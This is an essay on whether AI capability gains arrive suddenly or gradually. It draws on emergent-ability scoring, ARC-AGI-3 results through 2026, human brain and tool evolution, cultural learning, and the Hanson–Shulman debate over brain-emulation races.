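A model whose accuracy per digit rises steadily from 70 to 90 per cent seems to make almost no progress on the longer problems. It then appears to master them as its accuracy per digit rises from 90 to 99 per cent.

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by scoring them with a similar rule.

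But strict scoring is sometimes appropriate. A bank has no use for an account number with 18 correct digits out of 20, and a program with one serious error may not run. A model can improve steadily and still become useful suddenly, and somebody who sees only the finished products will notice a jump. The reply is strongest against the idea that something abrupt must have happened inside the model.

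Some abrupt changes don't depend on the scoring rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers on a scale that wraps round after 112, like a clock. The network soon memorised the sums it had seen but failed on new ones. Much later, it rapidly improved on new sums. The researchers examined its internal calculations and found that a general method for addition had been forming well before this improvement, hidden behind the memorised answers. As with EQU, the visible ability came late in a longer process.

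Chance also affects whether a network acquires an ability. Rosie Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small networks from different random starting values. At a given size, some copies learned to handle sequences longer than those in their training and others failed almost completely, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with network size. A laboratory that trained only one network at each size would see a sudden jump, at a size that depended partly on chance. So a single network can really have or lack an ability even though the odds of acquiring it change smoothly with size. This fits gradualism less well than the explanation from scoring does, because a developer who can afford only one very large training run could get either result.

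### ARC-AGI-3

One of the steepest recent rises in AI performance was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 simple video games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players see a grid of coloured cells and get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the scores at the launch on 25 March as 100 per cent for humans and 0.26 per cent for AI. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished, so the human score doesn't mean that everybody can solve every game. By November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent, though only on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

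The scoring rule accounts for some of the steepness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, defines the score for completing a level as the square of the human number of moves divided by the AI's number. If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1 per cent. Later levels also count for more than earlier ones, so in a game with five levels the first contributes a fifteenth of the total. An AI that completes the first level in three times the human number of moves, and then gets stuck, scores 0.7 per cent for the game. If it completed all five levels in twice the human number, it would score 25 per cent, and halving its moves would then raise its score to 100 per cent.

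Even so, progress came in several visible steps. The table shows successive leading scores on the foundation's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models.

| When | Model | Score | Points earned for each point missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.005 |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| By late July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 |
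| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 0.43 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 |
| By early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 4.3 |

In percentage points, progress looks negligible until June and then very fast. In the last column, each model improves on the one before by a factor of between 2.6 and 5.6, and no single step stands out. But nobody was plotting that ratio in March, so this also illustrates Yudkowsky's point that progress can look gradual once people know what to plot.

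AI Impacts' measure gives similarly divided results. The leading score rose by one point between the launch and 1 June. If that rise had continued in a straight line, Opus 5 arrived more than five years early. If the score had instead kept tripling every ten weeks or so, as it had just done, Opus 5 was only about four months early. Neither figure reaches the ten years AI Impacts requires for even a moderate discontinuity, although two scores are hardly enough to establish a trend.

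Recordings of the games also show partial skills behind the scores near zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by its fourth move that one action turned a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two actions to aim the container and then pour, and it scored zero. In another game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but kept abandoning the idea for theories based on Tetris or Pong.

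Later models overcame these weaknesses in stages. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 treated the games as systems of objects instead of pictures, and succeeded on early levels. Opus 5 then translated puzzles into algebraic notation, which researchers had not seen a model do before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. By September, GPT-6 Astra was inventing its own shorthand to track a game's rules and plan its moves, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes. The model needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels.

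### Two settings that tripled a score

One change on the way to 100 per cent does look like the sudden addition of a missing piece. The standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had a record of its moves but not of its reasons for them. In July OpenAI enabled two settings, one that kept the earlier reasoning and one that summarised old material instead of deleting it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score roughly tripled with no change to the network. In the paint game, where no leading model had got past the first level on the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six.

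The effect was even larger with GPT-6 Astra. At its medium reasoning setting, the model scored 38.6 per cent on the standard setup and 98.4 per cent on one that preserved its reasoning. That gap is wider than the range of scores between March and July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, responded to OpenAI's July results by accepting as fair general settings that any customer can use, but ruling out setups built for the test.

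A small change can therefore produce a very large gain when the rest of the system is ready for it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this of a missing piece such as long-term memory. But these settings didn't create a new mind. They only stopped the system from throwing away reasoning it had already done, so their role was like that of the last mutation before EQU.

They also gave OpenAI no lasting advantage. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent on the standard setup and 97.5 per cent with its own adapter. Small teams made rapid progress too. In the foundation's contest, entrants had to run their systems offline on limited hardware, and the winner scored 72.6 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.6 per cent on the public leaderboard with an openly available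 model and a single graphics card. The system saved confirmed rules and rejected theories in files for later use. Frieder credits the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

Memory does not explain everything. In the spring, the foundation had already tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a specially built set of tools and strategies. Its score rose from zero to 97.1 per cent on one game but stayed at zero on another. So the spring models could play at least some of the games with enough human guidance, but that guidance did not carry over to unfamiliar ones. By the autumn, leading models needed no such guidance.

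### Evidence that would decide the matter

A useful test would repeat Lenski's restarts with AI models, by running the models of March 2026 with the settings that OpenAI introduced in July. If Opus 4.6 went from 0.5 per cent to 50 per cent, most of the ability was already there and only one piece was missing, which would give people who expect sudden jumps a good example. If it stayed near zero, the later models' success must have depended on other improvements as well, as it did for the citrate-eating bacteria. The same experiment would work for any new method that seems to bring a sudden gain.

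Laboratories could also test the versions they save during training and publish the results, with partial credit for near misses. This would show whether a jump between two releases passed through a long series of intermediates that outsiders never saw, like those between Stebbins's mouse and elephant. If they can afford it, laboratories could also train several copies from different starting values to see whether a sudden advance was just a lucky run.

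ARC-AGI-3 can't settle the larger question, because it had no history before March 2026 and nobody plays its games for a living. A better test would be a measure that companies had already spent years and a lot of money trying to improve, such as the cost of completing a large software project. AI Impacts has said it would expect more jumps near human level if recent AI had made a substantial jump on a measure that people had already worked to improve. Gradualists should doubt their view if one new method brought ten years' worth of progress on such a measure, did the same when applied to much older models, and had no weaker version that anyone could have sold first. People who expect a sudden takeoff should consider it less likely if AI passed human level on many such measures and restarts kept showing that each apparent jump depended on a long series of earlier improvements.

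## What the rise of human intelligence shows

Both sides keep returning to human evolution because it is the only known case in which animals developed science, though nobody can restart it from a frozen sample, as Lenski's laboratory did with its bacteria. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees were a single species six or seven million years ago. Since then, humans have developed the technology to walk on the Moon, while chimpanzees use simple tools, such as sticks to fish for termites.

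People who expect a sudden takeoff point out how little seems to separate humans from chimpanzees. Their DNA differs at about 35 million of three billion letters, and most of those differences probably have no effect. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives humans about 86 billion neurons and chimpanzees an estimated 28 billion. By Hanson's count, animals have had brains for about 600 million years, so the human line developed these differences in roughly the last 1 per cent of that time. If three times as many neurons and some rewiring made so much difference to a brain, a modest change to an AI system might do the same. Laboratories have been tripling the size of their systems in less than a year. Yudkowsky's wider case for an abrupt takeoff draws heavily on this comparison.

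The argument also requires that the small biological change caused most of the large result, and did so fairly soon after it happened. Otherwise, something that happened in between may have been the main cause.

### A larger primate brain

Textbooks used to say that the human brain has 100 billion neurons. When a Brazilian laboratory asked senior neuroscientists in 2007 for the source of that number, none of them could name one. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes how her group there obtained a better number by breaking brain tissue down into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float freely, then counting the nuclei in samples.

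In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 35 times as much, compared with only about 11 times as much in primates. The primate rule, which the group worked out without human data, predicts 93 billion neurons for a brain of 1.5 kilograms. Men's brains have 86 billion on average. A rodent brain of the same weight would have only 12 billion, and a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 35 kilograms. The human cortex has fewer neurons than the rule predicts, 16 billion instead of 25 billion.

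The human brain looks much more like Dawkins's stretched DC-8 than like a new kind of organ. This fits gradualism, because no complex new structure had to appear at once. But it also helps the case for fast takeoff, because if the tissue is ordinary, having more of it may have been enough to get from stick tools to rockets. Herculano-Houzel suggests that ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that it may even cross thresholds. She estimates that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons and that humans have about three times as many as gorillas, yet only the second tripling led to science.

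But the total number of neurons can't be the whole explanation. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that elephants have about 251 billion neurons, three times the human number. Before that count, Herculano-Houzel had speculated in 2009 that they might have far fewer than humans. Nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, and only 5.6 billion are in the cortex. The location of neurons evidently matters, and the way they connect probably does too, though a count of nuclei can't reveal their connections.

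### Did the brain grow in jumps?

Even if the human brain is an ordinary primate brain, it could have reached its present size in a few sudden bursts. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tested this on the fossils of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. If brains grew mainly when new species appeared, early and late skulls of one species should be about the same size, and the next species should start out larger. If brains grew within species, a species' late skulls should be larger than its early ones.

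The researchers collected brain volumes for 285 individuals, but 184 had no estimate of body weight, the dates were only approximate, and experts disagreed about which species some skulls belonged to. The researchers therefore made 1,000 versions of the data, filling in the uncertain values at random from plausible ranges, and used 1,000 possible family trees. They accepted a result only if it was statistically significant in at least 95 per cent of the runs.

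Within a species, later skulls had larger brains relative to body size than earlier ones, and the number of times a lineage had split made no significant difference. Brain size also tended to increase faster in more recent species (a correlation of 0.74), and it increased fastest in Neanderthals. This pattern is evidence against a single leap in brain size, but it doesn't fit a constant rate of progress either.

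Some researchers read the fossils differently. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* describes growth from around 350 millilitres in the earliest hominins to a peak average of 1,499 in *Homo sapiens*. It emphasises long periods without growth, and argues that a process within species should have left a smoother record. But *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also found that growth accelerated. The best of its four models combined a trend towards larger brains with a rising rate of change, though it only narrowly beat a model with the rising rate alone.

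On either reading, brains grew far too slowly for a saltation. If they quadrupled over seven million years, with 25 years to a generation, they grew by an average of 0.0005 per cent per generation. That is about 200 times slower than Stebbins's imaginary mouse, whose growth nobody alive at the time would have noticed. If the growth had happened in a tenth of the time, it would still have been about 20 times slower than the mouse's.

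The dates are a bigger problem for the argument from suddenness. Average brain size peaked in the late Old Stone Age and has fallen since. Farming, writing and spaceflight all came after the peak, so people did not develop them by growing larger brains.

### When tools became too complicated to reinvent

Stone tools give a rough record of hominins' mental abilities. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates that the Oldowan, a tradition of striking sharp flakes from stones, began between 3.15 and 3.44 million years ago. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gaps in the record from African sites long enough to suggest that toolmakers had lost the skill and had to reinvent it.

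But hominins could pass on a skill for a very long time without improving it. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to determine when hominins came to depend on *cumulative culture*, knowledge that builds up over generations until nobody could work it all out alone in one lifetime. They counted the steps in different ways of making stone tools. Their sample was 62 toolmaking sequences from 57 sites, according to ScienceAlert's *a critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*.

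They also needed a baseline for what an individual can achieve without inherited knowledge. For this they used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stoneworking attempts by novices, and experiments in which stone was flaked at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) gives the range for this baseline and for the later periods.

| Period | Steps to make a tool |
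|---|---|
| Baseline without inherited knowledge | 1 to 6 |
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2 to 4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4 to 7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5 to 18 |

For well over two million years, toolmakers mostly did things a capable individual might have worked out alone. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* makes a similar claim about the earliest techniques, though other researchers think even these depended on accumulated know-how.

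The later increase, from 7 steps to 18 in 600,000 years, averages about one extra step every 55,000 years. ASU News calls this rapid, which it was compared with the previous two million years. People may have begun to depend on inherited knowledge much earlier than the tools suggest, since wood and hide rarely survive and 62 sequences are not many for such a long period. Like the skulls, the tools suggest a slow start followed by acceleration. They don't show a sudden jump in ability from one generation to the next.

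### One mutation for language?

Human language, which has no close equivalent in other animals, is a better candidate for a sudden change. Berwick and Chomsky argue that *Merge*, the operation that combines words into larger units, is either wholly present or wholly absent. They also think it appeared within about 100,000 years, too short a time for more than one important mutation to arise and spread.

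In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, Bart de Boer and colleagues accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and calculate what follows. A very helpful mutation spreads easily, so the question is how often one occurs. Nobody has good human data on this, so the researchers took the sizes of helpful mutations from an experiment on a virus, and rounded the result in favour of large ones. On their figures, an average helpful mutation gives its carrier about 3 per cent more offspring. Their formulas then give the following chances:

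| Extra offspring | Chance that a helpful mutation is at least this good | Chance that a mutation this good spreads to everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 3% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 1 in 160,000 | 28% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of offspring is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10 per cent, but it is also hundreds of billions of times rarer, so its better chance of spreading makes little difference. The researchers also simulated a population of 1,500 that accumulated improvements until the total advantage reached 100 per cent. Almost every run included an improvement of between 10 and 40 per cent, but a single mutation was exceedingly unlikely to provide the whole advantage. By the same figures, reaching it would typically take about 15 mutations. The short time available doesn't support the single-mutation explanation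 either, because several mutations can spread through a population at once.

*Language evolution and complexity considerations* disputes other parts of the single-mutation account, including the great leap forward around 100,000 years ago that the mutation was supposed to explain. More recent evidence suggests that *Homo sapiens* emerged through several steps in several groups.

Human mutations may not resemble those of a virus. Even with better data, the calculation would only measure how a mutation affects the number of offspring, not how it affects the mind. A mutation that made Merge possible might have given its first carriers only slightly more children, and become enormously important much later, when people had more to talk about. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a small genetic change with a huge delayed effect, which is enough to support the argument for a sudden takeoff.

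### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano's reply to the chimpanzee comparison relies on this difference between having more offspring and having more useful abilities. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes the reply at length and calls it the *changing selection pressures* argument.

A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on inventing technology or passing knowledge on. Simple changes may therefore have been available that would have made chimpanzees much better at both, but there was little selection for them. Natural selection doesn't favour traits for their future benefits, and it acts mostly on individuals, who may gain hardly anything from teaching a useful skill to the whole group. Once conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, they could improve very quickly. Christiano concludes that traits change smoothly when evolution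 is selecting for them, but can change abruptly when it isn't. AI developers are always selecting for usefulness, so it should rise smoothly.

Ngo finds this plausible but far from convincing. He sees only a 50 per cent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. As for why other animals have so little culture, he puts 45 per cent on Christiano's kind of explanation, that evolution didn't directly select for it, and another 15 per cent on cultural skills being too complicated for other species to acquire.

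The remaining 40 per cent goes to the possibility that culture isn't much use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time. On average, the tenth learner is the first to get it wrong. With 95 per cent accuracy it is the twentieth, and with 99 per cent the hundredth. A species that slowly got better at copying would therefore spend a very long time losing nearly everything it invented before it began to keep its inventions. This fits fairly well with the long period when stone tools barely changed. If this explanation is right, the sharp turn comes from how copying works rather than from what evolution neglected, so AI developers could run into similar turns however carefully they select for usefulness.

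Ngo also doubts that developers will do much better than evolution at noticing simple improvements, and gives only a 30 per cent chance that they will continually pursue all the powerful ones. AI researchers largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described their limitations in the 1969 book *Perceptrons*. If such an oversight lasts while computing power keeps growing, the missing idea may have a much larger effect when somebody tries it. Developers also choose the tasks a network trains on, while training shapes its inner workings. If they choose the tasks that are easiest to score, they may neglect something important, much as evolution did.

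The post drew some sharp objections. One reader thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which doesn't require developers to be cleverer than evolution. Even clumsy selection should produce smooth progress in usefulness if it selects for usefulness. The reader compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then picks up abstract algebra very quickly. A graph of the student's skill at algebra would show a sudden jump, but it would be odd to say that the student had overlooked algebra while studying physics.

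Ngo answered with a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Ngo asked whether the monkeys would get there much more smoothly than humans did. The reader thought they would, and Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not.

Another reader combined Ngo's two main estimates. If Christiano's argument needs both the simple changes in animals and the attentive developers, it has a 15 per cent chance of being right, so Ngo should have moved a long way towards a fast takeoff. He had moved only a little, because he thought that each further question left out more of what mattered. Some readers had taken the existence of simple changes as support for a *fast* takeoff, since if small changes could transform a chimpanzee, they might also transform a neural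 network. Because careful readers disagreed about which kind of takeoff the simple changes support, the answer to that question probably shouldn't change anyone's view very much.

Ngo's worry about overlooked improvements has since proved partly right. A simple change, using two settings that the standard setup had left out, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI reported the improvement within four months of the test's launch, which left much less time for unused computing power to build up than the decades when neural networks were out of fashion.

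### Knowledge that outlives its owner

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their success less to individual cleverness than to learning from one another. In his account, people who were good at learning useful know-how had an advantage. Their descendants had larger brains and added more know-how, which favoured still better learners. Püschel and colleagues note that the accelerating growth they found fits such a feedback.

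Sir John Franklin's expedition illustrates the idea. In 1846 ice trapped his two ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and all 129 men eventually died. Inuit families, who were no cleverer than the sailors, had lived in the region for centuries. They had inherited ways of hunting seals, sewing fur clothing and building snow houses that no crew could have invented in a winter or two.

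Experiments with apes point the same way. In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues gave the same set of tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from a demonstration. (A toddler's brain still has a lot of growing to do, so adults may well have other advantages too.)

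If Henrich is right, accumulated knowledge, more than the individual brain, explains why humans build rockets while chimpanzees use sticks. In that case, language models may already have passed the most important threshold, which is access to that knowledge. A chimpanzee born with a slight gift for language would have had nothing to read and nobody to talk to. A language model gets a large part of humanity's written knowledge from the start, so its developers have always had a reason to make it better at using that knowledge. Models have improved at this over many generations, with no sudden jump in their ability to understand books.

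A reasonable objection is that being able to absorb culture was not sufficient, since people probably had modern brains and full language for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. People also had to be numerous enough to keep adding to their culture. Similarly, an AI that has read everything might still lack its equivalent of farming, perhaps some way of producing new knowledge much faster than people do. Models already do part of the work of research, which suggests that they are acquiring this ability gradually, but we can't infer from this how quickly the rest will come.

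The cultural explanation also bears on whether one project would pull ahead. Know-how grew because many people shared it, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. But other apes couldn't copy it, so they didn't benefit. Competing laboratories can copy one another, which makes them more like neighbouring tribes than separate species. The comparison would favour a local takeoff if one company ran a million copies of a model and they learned only from each other.

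### Does AI training throw learning away?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope uses culture to argue that the rise of human intelligence is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. Pope starts from the fact that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes pass to the next generation, and those change very slowly.

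He assumes that a brain adjusts itself twice a second. Over a 20-year generation that makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while evolution makes one. If culture preserves even a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge builds up roughly 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes. On this account, individual brains had long been improving smoothly, and human abilities took off when culture began to preserve learning that had largely been wasted at the end of each generation.

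AI developers spend most of their computing on a few large training runs, rather than training billions of small models, deleting them all and making one tiny change to the design. OpenAI tuned its methods for GPT-4 partly on models that needed between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the computing. Each new leading model also uses far more computing than the one before, so even perfect reuse of all the earlier work would bring only a moderate gain. Pope concludes that AI has no untapped gain like the one culture gave humans. He still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, because AIs might speed up AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of human intelligence and easier to study in advance.

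Pope's figure of 100,000 depends almost entirely on the fraction of learning that culture preserves, and he made that fraction up. If culture preserved only a billionth, it would barely outpace evolution. His calculation also treats one adjustment in a brain as about equal to one generation of natural selection, and nobody knows how to compare the two. The argument works without an exact figure, but only if culture is far faster than evolution.

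A published reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, questions whether anyone knows the mechanism this well. Modern children are extraordinarily good at absorbing knowledge from adults, but this does not show that the ability started the whole process. It may be partly a result of culture, which changed which brains did well once it existed. The reply draws a comparison with chihuahuas, which are much more loyal and harmless than wolves. Nobody would explain the origin of chihuahuas by saying that their ancestors had an unused reserve of loyalty. The reply concludes that this partly undermines what Pope infers about AI.

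Pope says that people should stop mentioning evolution if they understand what caused the human leap and that cause doesn't apply to AI. The objection seriously weakens his argument by challenging the first condition. But it doesn't restore the original argument for a sudden takeoff, because nobody can say that AI is about to repeat the human leap without knowing what caused it.

AI also discards more learning than Pope's comparison suggests. A model may spend an afternoon working out how a company's software fits together, then lose most of what it learned when the session ends. Thousands of copies may work out the same thing on the same day. This looks much like animals that learn all their lives and pass nothing on. Developers can already keep some of this learning by saving notes and training later models on records of earlier work. But if they found a much better way to keep and combine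 what all the copies learn, the gain might be larger than Pope allows.

### One case, observed by its own product

People can study the rise of human intelligence only because it happened, and that would be true whether such a thing happens on most planets with animals or on one in a billion. The fact that it happened is therefore very weak evidence of how easily it happens. For the same reason, nobody can dismiss a freak event, such as fifty helpful mutations in one newborn, merely because it was so improbable, since any species that owed its existence to such an event would find it in its past. Evidence against one has to come from the record of skulls and tools, which does count against it.

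The record supports gradual growth in brains and a slow, accelerating build-up in tools. It is also consistent with small biological changes eventually having enormous effects. Evolution was not selecting for technology, much of the progress came from culture, and copying may have its own threshold. Each of these factors could have produced roughly the same history, but they have different implications for AI.

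A rough calculation shows how much one such case should change someone's estimate. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that intelligence has a sharp threshold which AI will also meet. Suppose also that a history like the human one is 80 per cent likely if this is true, and 40 per cent likely if it is false, since changing selection or culture could have produced it anyway. The human case then raises the chance from 20 to 33 per cent. This increase is significant, but much smaller than people usually want from the comparison.

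Some findings would be stronger evidence. Ngo's monkeys would take far too long to breed, but biologists could select a faster-growing animal for its ability to copy skills from others. If the animals got steadily better at building up shared skills, Christiano's reply would look much stronger. If they barely improved over many generations of this selection and then improved abruptly, gradualists would lose their best explanation of the human case. Their case would also be weaker if geneticists traced most of the human gift for learning from others to a handful of mutations. New archaeological sites that showed intermediate stages in the slow climb from 7 steps to 18, or dated its start much earlier, would make the rise look even less sudden.

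The most relevant test may come from AI itself. A laboratory could let thousands of copies of a model keep what they learn and pass it on. If their abilities continued along the existing trend, that would suggest AI had already got most of the benefit of culture from its training data. If the model suddenly became able to do work that had seemed years away, with no increase in size, the chimpanzee comparison would deserve much more weight than it does now.

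## Does digitisation happen one system at a time?

Humans kept their lead over other apes partly because apes couldn't copy what humans knew. A similar argument about software would support a local takeoff:

1. An ability that only brains have had becomes digital first in one particular system.
2. The system's owner can copy it, speed it up and edit it, which nobody can do with a person.
3. The owner can do this faster than rivals can build or obtain an equivalent.
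4. So most of the gain stays with one project.

The first step is almost trivially true, because some system has to be first. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, and by 2018 anybody could download a program that beat professionals. DeepMind's lead lasted a couple of years and gave it no power over anyone, since being good at Go doesn't help much with anything else. The argument therefore depends on the third step, and on the owner being able to use the ability to extend its lead.

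### A race to the first emulation

Brain emulation fits the argument best, because one successful scan would digitise nearly everything a skilled person can do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared emulation to moving an existing program to a new type of computer instead of writing one from scratch.

An emulated person could start work at once, and so could every copy. Hanson gives the example of a contract lawyer who would agree to be copied if the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. If even a few lawyers would agree to this, their copies multiply until wages in contract law fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers may then be copies of one woman. Even with this extreme concentration of people, projects need not be concentrated, because her copies could work for hundreds of competing firms.

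In *Emulations Go Foom*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson thought nobody would pay a trillion dollars for a 1 per cent chance of emulating a brain. If the price fell below a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Once one succeeded, money would pour in. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he expected rivals to copy the successful approach rather than start again. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

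The first emulation might also cost more to run than a person earns. Its makers would then have to simplify the model, checking after each change that the emulation was still sane. Hanson expected the first several tenfold cuts in cost to come easily and further cuts to come much more slowly. Different teams might be first to emulate a brain, to sell emulations, and to make them cheap. The winners could earn trillions, and their country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did, but Hanson didn't expect the winners to take over the world.

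### Engineers who can be copied

Carl Shulman replied the same day in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, arguing that a project would gain most by emulating its own engineers. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project no longer has to look for experts, and its only limit is its supply of computers. An emulated engineer running at high speed could master an unfamiliar field in a few days, and the project could then make thousands of copies.

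Shulman put this into an equation:

ds/dt = h × e

Here *s* is the project's knowledge, measured in researcher-years, and *h* is the amount of hardware it has. The efficiency *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. As the researchers learn more, each emulation needs less hardware, so *e* rises with *s*.

Suppose a project's knowledge doubles in a year, and *e* rises in proportion to it. After a year, each machine runs twice as many researchers. If a government had given the project ten times the hardware at the start, each doubling would have taken a tenth of a year, and each machine would run 1,024 times as many. But if *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, the extra hardware raises the year's improvement from 1.4-fold to 5.1-fold. That would be welcome, but it is hardly an explosion. (Both results are too optimistic if a million researchers working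 at once repeat much of each other's work.)

Shulman thought a government could hand over a large part of a country's server farms. A private company could earn the money by selling games, books and music online without saying who had made them.

Hanson accused Yudkowsky of a basic economic confusion. He argued that being good at making emulations brings in money, but any rich company can invest in research. The leader doesn't get its own emulations cheaply either, because it gives up the rent a customer would have paid for each one it uses. If an emulated engineer costs $10 an hour to run and rents for $100, using one costs the leader $100. Yudkowsky answered that the leader still gets its researchers "wholesale instead of retail".

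Hanson's reasoning works in a competitive market. But a company with the only working design would limit its sales to keep the price up, and any computers left over could run more engineers for little more than $10 an hour. Shulman therefore has the better case while the monopoly lasts, though he and Hanson disagreed about how long that would be.

Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether the copies would cooperate. Shulman expected copies of a carefully chosen person to share the same aims, and thought the project could restore them from saved versions if their values drifted. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. Nobody has evidence about how a million copies of one person would behave.

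### Which piece arrives last

Emulating a brain requires a scan of it, a model of how its parts work, and enough computing power to run the emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 random scenarios from ranges he thought plausible to estimate when each would be ready. He then repeated the estimate with older data on the cost of computing.

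| Last to be ready | Share of scenarios | Share with the older data | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | 32% | Emulations of small animals give plenty of warning |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | A few scanned people may supply most of the copies |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A breakthrough may come suddenly, after years of apparent stagnation |

If computing comes last, the first emulations will be few and expensive. James Miller, another contributor to the 2008 debate, imagined a group that spends $300 million renting computers worth $3 billion for a thousand hours. Its emulation takes ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. Everybody would know that cheap emulations were coming and would have years to prepare. Miller wasn't very reassured by this, because he expected governments to spend those years racing each other.

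If scanning or neuroscience comes last, there may be an *overhang*, meaning resources such as computing power are already available when the missing piece arrives. Suppose computing halves in price every two years, and scientists work out the model twenty years after the computing became affordable. The first project could then run 1,024 emulations for what one would have cost twenty years earlier.

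Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations that could be run for a million dollars on the day the first one works. When computing power was the last requirement to be met, that number was never more than one. Most of the typical scenarios stayed below 1,000, but a quarter of them reached several billion. He warned readers to take his predictions "with a great deal of salt" because they largely combine his own guesses.

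Delay can therefore make the change more abrupt. Hanson argued in 1994 that if politicians delayed emulation while computers kept improving, the transition would be more sudden and less equal, and he preferred to speed up the research.

But an overhang favours one project only while its method stays secret, or if that project already controls much of the hardware. If hundreds of companies own the computers, rivals that learn the method can also expand overnight.

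### Where emulation stands

Human brain emulation is still a long way off. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reconstructing one neuron had fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But nobody has recorded every signal from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation.

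In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, and the researchers had to guess most of the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells. Schons and the Allen Institute, a research centre in Seattle, both expect a real emulation of a human brain within a few decades.

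Schons also thinks researchers could now map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so mapping one at the same price per neuron would cost $120 billion. Prices will probably fall, but if the cost stayed near $120 billion, there would not be the dozens of competing groups that Hanson imagined, and the winner could hardly keep the project secret.

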